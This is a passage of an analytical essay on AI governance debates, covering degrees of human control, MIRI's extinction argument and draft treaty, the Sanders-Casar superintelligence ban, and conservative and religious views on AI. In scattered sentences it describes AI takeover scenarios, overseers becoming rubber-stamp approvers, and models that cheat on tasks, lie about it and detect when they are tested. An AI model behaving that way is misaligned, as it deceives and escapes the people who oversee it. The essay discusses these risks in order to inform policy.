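The distinction explains most of the remarks Mills quoted against him. When Amodei said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives are at stake, he could have meant tasks. The distinction explains less well a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered this only as one possibility and added that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values, so the passage doesn't prove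 that he wants AI to rule. But it suggests that the line between a task and government is harder to draw than his reply implies.

Mills also cited an Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates it to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval, and finds Amodei's public statements consistent with his denial. The slide is better evidence of how somebody at Anthropic thought in 2023 than of what Amodei thinks now.

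Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei's charge seems largely right. OpenAI's and Meta's agents also take over more and more of the work, and a customer would struggle to find a product that reflects a different philosophy.

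Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has explained why slogans might not help. In a Harvard lecture, which OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*, he described a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest its money better than people can. If human managers only slow the business down, competition will push them to leave decisions to the AI. Once most companies have done this, people will have lost control of the economy without anyone having chosen that outcome. Ball, who was giving his own views, thinks many people in the industry silently expect this.

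The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, says Ball was willing to restrict some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. These measures are hard to reconcile with the principles of his own team at OpenAI, which prefers laws that empower individuals and small organisations to laws that centralise power. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that no company has a workable plan for avoiding a handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes to use well-behaved AI systems to watch the others and stay ahead of them, but he accepts that this requires a cap on the rate of progress and doesn't know how to impose one.

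### Four degrees of control

Both sides in this dispute use "human control" to mean several arrangements. The table separates four of them, using the example of a city that relies on AI to deal with floods.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommends evacuating a district | The mayor makes every decision |
| Acting under veto | Issues the order in an hour unless someone objects | The mayor can cancel any order in time |
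| Acting alone | Issues orders itself under the city's rules | The council writes the rules and can withdraw the power |
| Ruling | Decides which districts to protect and which to abandon | Nobody can overrule it or remove it |

Amodei's distinction roughly separates the first three rows from the last. A self-driving car acts alone, but its passengers choose the destination and legislators can ban it from the road. Wang and Altman also seem to mean the last row when they warn about a handover of society. On this reading, the three men disagree much less than the headlines suggested.

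In practice, the degrees can be hard to tell apart, because a veto means little if the person who holds it approves everything. One Percent Rule's *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* gives the example of AES, an American power company whose AI agents cut an audit from 14 days to an hour, and asks whether the person left supervising is still exercising judgement. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes researchers who fear that people will become thoughtless "approvers". An auditor with an hour can't recheck two weeks of work, so the company would have to pay for slower checks on a sample of it, and a competitor might not.

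A formal power to withdraw an AI system's authority can also be unusable in practice. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes. If machines did all three jobs, a government could ignore people who withheld their cooperation. The council in the table can withdraw its flood system's authority today because engineers know how to run the pumps without it, but that knowledge might be lost after twenty years of relying on the system.

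### When AI would decide better than elected officials

Suppose a city has to decide 1,000 times whether to evacuate a district. Its mayors would get 150 decisions wrong without help, and the AI system would get 50 wrong. If the mayors can veto the system's decisions and do so 60 times, they might correct 20 of its mistakes but overturn 40 of its good decisions, which makes 70 mistakes in all. That is 20 more than if the system acted alone, but 80 fewer than if the mayors decided without AI. Many voters would probably accept the 20 extra mistakes to keep an elected person responsible. Others might reasonably let the system act alone and keep only the power to change its rules.

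These figures depend on agreement about what counts as a mistake. The council still has to decide how many needless evacuations are worth one life saved, and whether to protect a poor district or a richer one where the damage would cost more. A good forecasting record doesn't show that a system has the right answer to either question.

The hard case is one in which the system does have the right answer, and residents looking back ten years later nearly always prefer its choices to the council's, even on questions like these. Someone who cares only about results would then let the system rule. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, recalls that the bioethicist Nick Agar answered a similar argument about enhanced humans by saying that people who live under an incomprehensible but benevolent power are still ruled by it. Amodei's comparison with autocracy leads to the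 same conclusion.

One obvious objection is that people who drown because of a worse decision never agreed to give up their lives for anyone's self-government. Democracies also let judges and central bankers make major decisions that voters can't individually overrule. But legislators can change a central bank's mandate, judges give reasons that other people can understand, and judges and central bankers eventually leave office. A city could similarly require published reasons for an AI system's decisions and have the system's authority expire unless the council renews it. The city would then keep most of the benefit without being ruled by the system, as long as it could still manage floods on its own. If voters refused to renew a system that was saving lives, some people would die, but Amodei's principle implies that the voters would still be entitled to refuse.

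## Human survival and a halt to superintelligence

Halt advocates want governments to stop anyone from building a system capable of ruling, so that voters never face that choice. Their first priority is that humanity survives and keeps the power to choose its own future. They most fear extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, because people couldn't undo either. They don't trust competing companies to stop on their own, so they look to national laws and a treaty between the United States and China. They would give up any benefits of superintelligence for decades if necessary.

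Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has made the case in the most detail. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, presented it to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed, which contains a draft of the treaty MIRI would like governments to sign.

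### The extinction argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies could build superintelligence soon.
2. Their current methods don't reliably give an AI system the goals they intend.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat human resistance.
4. Humanity would get no second try.

Scher and colleagues note that within five years, AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. They think a feedback loop could then produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Sceptics answer that such a loop could easily stall, because even AIs that do research without tiring would have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

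There is now some evidence about the loop. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That makes the loop hard to dismiss as speculation, though a doubling is well short of an intelligence explosion. If the sceptics are right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody could build, but limits on training would still hold back ordinary systems.

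The premise about goals rests on how developers make AI. Automated training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

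One objection is that today's models usually understand what people want and do it. Replying to the physicist Max Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), a reader who leans towards building superintelligence called MIRI's claims about goals going astray "undersupported". Scher and colleagues point to faults that developers have tried and failed to remove. Users still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, admitted in September that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

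These faults show that the methods are unreliable. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have goals incompatible with human survival, since a model that cheats on a coding test may be harmless otherwise. Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models can now detect when people are testing them.

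Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that resistance to a superintelligence would fail. Someone playing against the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Like the program, a superintelligence wouldn't need to hate its opponents to defeat them. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

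Chess players start with equal pieces, however, and a grandmaster would lose to a competent amateur who had an extra queen and two extra rooks. Humanity would start with the power stations, factories and armies, and perhaps with other AI systems on its side, as LeCun expects. MIRI's supporters reply that software can break into computers, earn money and hire people, and that AI defenders trained by the same methods may have the same faults. Humanity's advantage also shrinks whenever a company or army puts AI in charge of something physical. Nobody can safely test this premise, so people's confidence in it depends largely on how much they think intelligence can make up for a lack of resources.

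The book compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch, to argue that developers won't get a second try. The reader who doubted MIRI's claims about goals also found it "deeply implausible" that developers could learn nothing useful from slightly weaker systems. MIRI can accept that they would learn a good deal and still worry that a weaker system may behave well only because it would lose a fight. The first real test would then come with a system that could win. Most lessons should carry over if each model is only a little more capable than the last, but if AI speeds up AI research, developers may face bigger jumps with less time between them.

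### How certain the argument has to be

The book's title expresses near certainty, and Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95%. Getting 95% from four premises requires giving each one a probability of nearly 99%, assuming the earlier ones are true. Few people who have considered the objections would go that high.

But Scher and colleagues need much less. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. The total reaches 10% if each of the four premises is given about 56%. Doubt about a single premise would have to be very strong to bring it below that. Someone who gave the other three premises 80% each would have to put the doubtful one below 20%.

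Even if the risk is 10%, a halt is the right response only if it would reduce that risk by more than careful development would. Safety advocates disagree about whether it would.

### "Never", "not yet" and "carefully"

In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. Tegmark says he offered it to the head of every leading American AI company, and none of them signed.

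Tegmark concluded that the safety community had split into two camps. Camp A wants to win the race to superintelligence safely, because it thinks somebody will build it anyway, while Camp B wants nobody to race. Tegmark also found that Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding standards like those for new medicines. That difference has since narrowed, as Amodei now wants a law too.

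Some readers objected that Camp B included both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it was safe. Others answered that both groups wanted the same thing for now, and that a later government could lift any ban. They are probably right about the next few years, but people who hope for superintelligence eventually might oppose measures that could prevent it permanently, such as dismantling the industry that makes advanced chips.

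An OpenAI employee gave different reasons for not signing. The employee said that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how working on it differs from working on AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would lead developers to work in secret. Tegmark thinks legislators can settle definitions once there is enough political will for a ban. Many laws develop this way, but agreeing on definitions doesn't address the worry about secrecy, which depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden project.

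OpenAI's leaders have moved closer to Camp B's language. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes their plan for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would relax as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would keep building up to each limit. Under the October 2025 statement, work on superintelligence would stop first, and the burden of proof would fall on anyone who wanted to resume it.

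### What should follow a halt

The groups campaigning for a halt have different plans for the time after it.

| Group | How long the halt should last | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Until researchers know how to align superintelligence, potentially decades | Aligned superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Until developers can show that more powerful systems are safe and democratically controlled | More powerful AI on those terms |
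| Stop AI | For good | A future without superintelligence |
| ControlAI | About 20 years at first | International oversight, then powerful AI that people can control |
| Future of Life Institute | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Controllable AI tools meanwhile, and superintelligence only if both conditions hold |

As MIRI's row shows, Yudkowsky still hopes for much of what he wanted as an Extropian, which may surprise people who think of him as an enemy of technology. He objects that the companies are pursuing it in the wrong order, while Stop AI also rejects the goal itself.

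A successful halt would probably divide these allies. MIRI would want generous funding for alignment research, but Stop AI would have reason to oppose that funding, because a breakthrough would weaken the case for a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues also invite support from people who care more about unemployment or war than about misalignment. Someone who joined to protect jobs would still have reason to support the halt after researchers solved alignment, because an obedient superintelligence could replace workers too.

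### How a treaty would work

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore starts with a council of the United States and China, which would bring in other countries by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

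The treaty's main limit would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

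Inspectors could enforce a halt because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by following sales, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one.

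The chip limit fits the upper training limit fairly well. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at a common level of precision, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in about two weeks, so someone with a small hidden group of chips could do training that requires approval without getting it.

More efficient training methods would weaken any fixed limit. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after four years what had once required about 80 times as many. The treaty would therefore also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help expose violations. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce, because researchers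 can develop new ideas without large numbers of chips.

Countries that defected from the treaty would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat might deter a small country, but an airstrike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the treaty would last only as long as both wanted it.

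Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the institutions enforcing the halt would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the current race does. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. One of Tegmark's readers had complained that Yudkowsky's book left the details of a treaty "as an exercise for the reader". The draft supplies most of those details, but it gives a government that doesn't already fear superintelligence little reason to sign.

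The plan is also partly out of date, because it was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research. If existing models already speed up that research, as METR's estimate suggests, letting everyone keep using them would no longer stop progress. Inspectors would have to find out what the models were being used for, which is much harder than checking whether chips are training a new one.

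### The Sanders and Casar bill

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it three weeks later.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's main definition after first summarizing it. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. By 23 September, the ban applied to AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity.

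The bill combines this permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's upper limit. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. After that, companies would need its approval to deploy them. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

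MIRI's treaty limits what goes into a system, whereas the permanent ban depends on what the system can do. Capability is a better measure of danger, but a regulator may not learn what a system can do until it exists. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, which assumes that a superintelligence would not stop officials from destroying it.

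The bill partly avoids this problem by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. In Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the ban would outlaw systems already in use. The objection looks sound, because one listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do that. Some halt advocates might welcome a ban on current systems, but Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

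In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. That bill would need to define the term, which, according to Schlangen, appears once in the current bill without a definition.

The bill has also divided safety advocates. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Swante Scholz, a DeepMind engineer who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had earlier called for a verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill would tell officials to pursue such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on one. MIRI estimates that a pause by one country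 would gain about six months.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Even if Congress passed them, Trump would probably veto them. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, between the bill's announcement and its introduction. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him complaining that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

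He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so his resignation is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt for the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI. The resignation isn't evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, because he also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that companies under pressure to race would start to cut corners.

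Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by then, executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose the restraint they couldn't manage alone. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the technology.

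Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, although Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. Its effect on policy is harder to measure. Common Dreams mentions the warning as background to the Sanders and Casar bill, but Sanders had announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation but gave other reasons. The resignation probably did more to make the public listen than to give politicians or executives new ideas.

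Coxon also asked for less than many halt advocates do. He wanted the American companies to agree on a pace. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he suggested that even a temporary pause on improving capabilities might be necessary. His position is closer to Amodei's slowdown than to a permanent ban.

### A superintelligence shown to be safe

The October 2025 statement would keep a halt on superintelligence in place until experts broadly agree it can be built safely and the public wants it. The halt would therefore continue without public support, even if nearly every expert who once warned about extinction came to agree that researchers had solved alignment. One of Tegmark's readers would have signed the safety condition but rejected the requirement for public support, because smallpox vaccination and seat-belt laws were also unpopular at first.

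The comparison with seat belts is a little unfair, since a superintelligence could run a country. Everyone would have to live with it, including people who had voted against it, and that seems a good reason to ask them even if they might choose badly. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, and most Americans could be in favour while most of the world was against.

The experts would also have to decide how much risk to accept. If they insisted on certainty, "not until it is safe" would mean "never", because nobody can prove that a complex system will never fail. If they accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the expected loss would be about 820,000 lives, roughly the number of people who now die every five days. Many people would take that risk for a cure for ageing. Stop AI would need another reason to refuse, such as a wish not to depend on a mind that people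 can't understand.

### A ban that works but forgoes cures

If the ban held but researchers never solved alignment, people could still use existing AI and build specialised medical tools. Medicine would therefore continue to improve, though the limits might slow it down. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would have needed an exception under MIRI's treaty.

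The ban would do more harm the longer it lasted. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a ban lasting two centuries would leave more than a billion people to die. Halt advocates can reply that a later generation could lift the ban, while extinction is permanent. This is a strong reason to start with a ban while the risk is high, but it is less persuasive if the officials who enforce the ban gain power from it and don't want it to end.

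A treaty could lapse every ten years unless governments renewed it, which would force them to review the evidence. MIRI might object that a single careless vote could then kill everyone. If governments kept the ban too long, they could at least lift it at the next vote, though that would be too late for people who had died in the meantime.

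## Preserving work, family and faith

A halt to superintelligence would leave today's chatbots and workplace AI in use, and some critics already see those as the problem. Right populists, social conservatives and many religious bodies want people to keep meaningful work, raise children without machines standing in for parents and friends, and live in communities that run their own affairs. They most fear a future in which people have everything they need but depend on companies and machines for it, and no longer know what their lives are for. This could happen even if much of what accelerationists promise came true. These groups would give up some growth and convenience to leave many decisions to parents, congregations, towns and states.

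### Three camps on the American right

Republicans are divided over this vision. The American Conservative describes sceptics who draw on Christian social thought and on memories of globalisation, when factories closed faster than workers could find comparable jobs. They include Senator Josh Hawley and two governors, Florida's Ron DeSantis and Utah's Spencer Cox. The techno-optimists are the smallest camp, but they have money and allies at the top of government, and they tend to treat the interests of the biggest AI companies as America's own. The large middle group, which includes Senator Ted Cruz, usually sides with the optimists and makes minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for their power.

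The split was easy to see on one day in September 2025. Hawley attacked Silicon Valley at a conference of nationalist conservatives in Washington, and that evening Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to President Trump at a dinner nearby, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Hawley told the conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). He argued that human limits teach humility and compassion, and that people who try to escape those limits will end up ruling everyone else.

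Another writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism a fringe notion and the wrong enemy. It is fringe among voters, but less so among the people who first set out to build AGI, several of whom came from transhumanist circles. The sceptics' case doesn't depend on transhumanism, though, because a parent can object to a chatbot that flirts with children whatever its makers believe about immortality.

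In June 2026, Hawley told a gala held by American Compass (2026), a populist think tank, that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant". Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, gives reasons to expect Republicans to choose the boardroom. The tech right brings donations, and a party that presides over the AI boom can't easily campaign against it. The workers most exposed to AI are also young, urban and in office jobs, so they tend to vote for Democrats. This last reason is the weakest, since Leicht also thinks that anxiety about losing a job influences voters more than job losses do, and anxiety can spread well beyond the people at risk.

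### Children, jobs and data centres

Hawley puts children first. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he describes hearing from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot urged their son not to tell them he was struggling. Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, the bill would also keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate human relationships. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 22 to 0 in April.

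Other Republicans would leave more to parents. DeSantis proposed letting minors use chatbots only with parental consent (Bloomberg Government, *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers*, 2026). Cruz's bill, summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), would also require consent. It would let parents monitor a child's use through family accounts, limit how long a chatbot talks and how much it remembers, and give teenagers without such an account the most protective settings. Hawley compares AI to drinking and driving, which the law doesn't leave to each family. The comparison is reasonable if companions are that dangerous, but people who defend parental authority need strong evidence before they overrule parents.

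The available figures on AI companionship are easy to misread. Point of View, a Christian broadcaster, reports that 42% of high-school students say they or someone they know have used AI for companionship. If every student had ten close acquaintances and only 5% of students used AI this way, about 43% could truthfully say yes. The survey therefore doesn't show that two in five students use AI for companionship themselves, though the deaths and the sexual conversations are reason enough to act.

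The sceptics' plans for jobs are much less detailed. Hawley wants the government to find out what is happening in the labour market and pay to help workers adapt, which would ease job losses without preventing them. Steve Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which a rich technology elite controls ordinary Americans, but that warning doesn't protect jobs either. The American Conservative thinks the sceptics are vague here because the labour question makes Republicans uncomfortable. To stop an insurer from replacing its claims clerks with machines, a government would have to tell it whom to employ or tax it for using the machines, and unions ask for such powers more readily than Republicans do.

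The sceptics have had some success on data centres. In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, the council approved a $6 billion data centre after residents had spent hours asking about electricity, land values and water. A few weeks later, Hawley writes, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. In May, DeSantis signed a law that he said keeps local governments' "authority to reject data center development" (Costeines, 2026, *DeSantis Signs Legislation Regulating AI Data Centers, Protections for Ratepayers*). The law also stops utilities from passing the centres' costs on to other customers.

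### What religious bodies mean by dignity

The religious case begins with the book of Genesis, in which God makes human beings in his own image. The National Association of Evangelicals concludes from this that people must develop, use and regulate AI in ways that uphold every person's God-given dignity. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from the Southern Baptists' publishing house, adds that being made in God's image makes people fundamentally distinct from machines. Evangelicals were working on AI before ChatGPT. A guide from ERLC, the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, traces their efforts to a 2019 statement that more than 70 leaders signed.

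Dignity in this sense is a worth that everyone has equally and nobody can lose. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) include one about disabled people, which calls their worth "undiminished by physical, intellectual, or developmental differences". The resolution isn't about AI, but its principle matters here because, if people's worth came from their intelligence, a machine more intelligent than all of them would be worth more than any of them. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, a 2025 appeal by experts from many faiths, applies the same idea to AI and says that no artificial processing, however sophisticated, should devalue human intelligence.

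Welfare is different because it measures how well a person's life is going. It can rise and fall, and a government can trade one person's welfare against another's. A care home might give a woman with dementia a talking machine that she takes for her daughter. If she becomes happier and calmer, her welfare has improved. Someone who starts from dignity can still object that the staff are deceiving her and owe her the truth, or at least a human visitor. Her greater happiness alone doesn't answer that objection, though the objection may not always be decisive, since the truth could distress her every day.

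Catholic teaching also applies the idea of dignity to work. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* warned of the dangers of AI and of technology more generally, and the American sceptics welcomed it. An earlier Vatican note, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), described human intelligence as belonging to a whole person with a body and relationships, and held that AI should complement it rather than replace it. The note also repeated Pope Francis's warning against letting technology increasingly replace human work. In Argentina in November 2026, Leo urged governments to treat access to work as a measure of economic progress, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Unregulated AI Threatening Jobs and Workers' Dignity* (2026). By that measure, a country that doubled its income but lost half its jobs could have gone backwards. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*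 (2026) reports that he cautioned against dismissing the warnings about AI but said he could still "sleep at night".

Interfaith statements connect dignity with control. Jewish and Christian leaders met in Rome in October 2025 and signed the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), which asks governments, businesses and believers to protect human dignity by keeping AI safe and "under responsible human control". One signatory, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, later warned that a "pro-human worldview" wouldn't emerge by itself. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), he urges believers to shape the technology before it shapes them. The *Fraternity* appeal goes further and calls for laws against delegating too many decisions to AI. On this view, doing so would be wrong even if the machines decided well. Dario Amodei has said something similar about government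 by AI.

The Southern Baptists' proposed resolution on the "gathered church" gives an unusually clear example of something that better technology can't supply. It accepts digital tools as aids to ministry, but holds that baptism and the Lord's Supper require people to be physically together. An AI system might well write a better sermon than the local pastor, but the argument would still hold, because the purpose of gathering is to be with the other members and answer to them.

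Ordinary believers are less united than these documents suggest. In a survey of 1,039 American evangelicals, reported in Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*, 25% viewed AI positively, 38% negatively and 28% neutrally. Most considered it simply a tool, as Hawley does, whereas the Brentwood statement holds that technology "is not morally neutral". If AI is only a tool, churches need only rules against bad uses, but if it also changes the people who use it, a pastor who has it write every sermon may lose the habit of study, even if each sermon is sound.

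### A generous income without jobs

Hawley would still see a "crisis of meaning" if AI did all the paid work and everyone received $80,000 a year. He argues that work builds communities, supports families and lets people feel they have earned a place in society. He writes of a guaranteed income: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." He calls the link between work and meaning an empirical observation, but offers no data.

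Some evidence supports him. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had far more free time. But they had become very poor, so the study can't show what a generous income would have done.

The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb came closer to separating the two. In German survey data, long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although little else about their lives had changed. Apparently much of the pain came from failing to do what others expected of them. In a world without jobs, nobody would be expected to have one, so that pain might fade. But retired people have a working life to look back on, and a 20-year-old in that world would not, so Hawley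 may still be right about the young.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with the religious one. If God gives everyone equal worth, losing a job can't reduce it, any more than never having been able to work does. Unemployment threatens another kind of dignity, the standing that comes from being useful to others. That is a real loss, but people can also be useful through unpaid work, such as raising children, caring for a sick relative or running a congregation. Social conservatives have long wanted more parents to be able to stay at home with young children, and a guaranteed income would make that easier. Pope Francis wrote in his 2020 book *Let Us Dream* that the idea was worth exploring.

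A machine might eventually outperform people at these tasks too, but a child would still want her own father at her school play, even if a machine were a more attentive spectator. The value of work beyond income seems most secure where people need a particular person and least secure where they need only the result, as in insurance, where most customers just want their claims paid.

A stronger reason to distrust the guaranteed income is that it would make people dependent. People who live on a payment can't strike, so they are exposed to the danger Dean Ball describes, a government that no longer needs their cooperation. This objection would hold even if everyone found life without a job meaningful.

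### Bad jobs and machine friends

Talk about the dignity of labour can sound hollow to someone who works nights in a warehouse where software times every movement. Many jobs are dull, dangerous or humiliating, and people do them only for the money. In Catholic teaching, the value of work comes first from the person who does it, not from the kind of work it is, as Pope John Paul II wrote in *Laborem exercens* (1981). On this view, employers have to make jobs fit for people. That argument supports improving the warehouse, but it gives little reason to save a job that a machine could do if the worker had something better to go to. Hawley argues more persuasively that there is often nothing better nearby, and that the people who praise such transitions rarely bear the hardship.

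Adults may also prefer a machine's company. Hawley's and Cruz's bills concentrate on minors, which avoids the hardest part of this objection. Critics of AI companions can reply that companies design some of these products to hold people's attention, so habitual use isn't always a considered choice. They can add that friendship depends on other people being available. For example, a choir may close if half its members stay home with their chatbots, even if the rest want to keep singing.

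But television has also drawn many people away from choirs, and few conservatives would ban it. The effect on other people is a better argument for supporting clubs and churches than for restricting what adults do at home. A housebound widower who talks to an AI companion every evening may not be depriving anyone of anything. His neighbours could visit him, and if they don't, taking the companion away would only leave him lonelier.

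### Conservative distrust of regulation

These aims require considerable government intervention, though their supporters usually want less of it. Hawley asks for "binding legal requirements", and the sceptics' child-safety plans depend on age checks. Keeping children out may require adults to show identification too, which would give more personal data to companies the sceptics already distrust.

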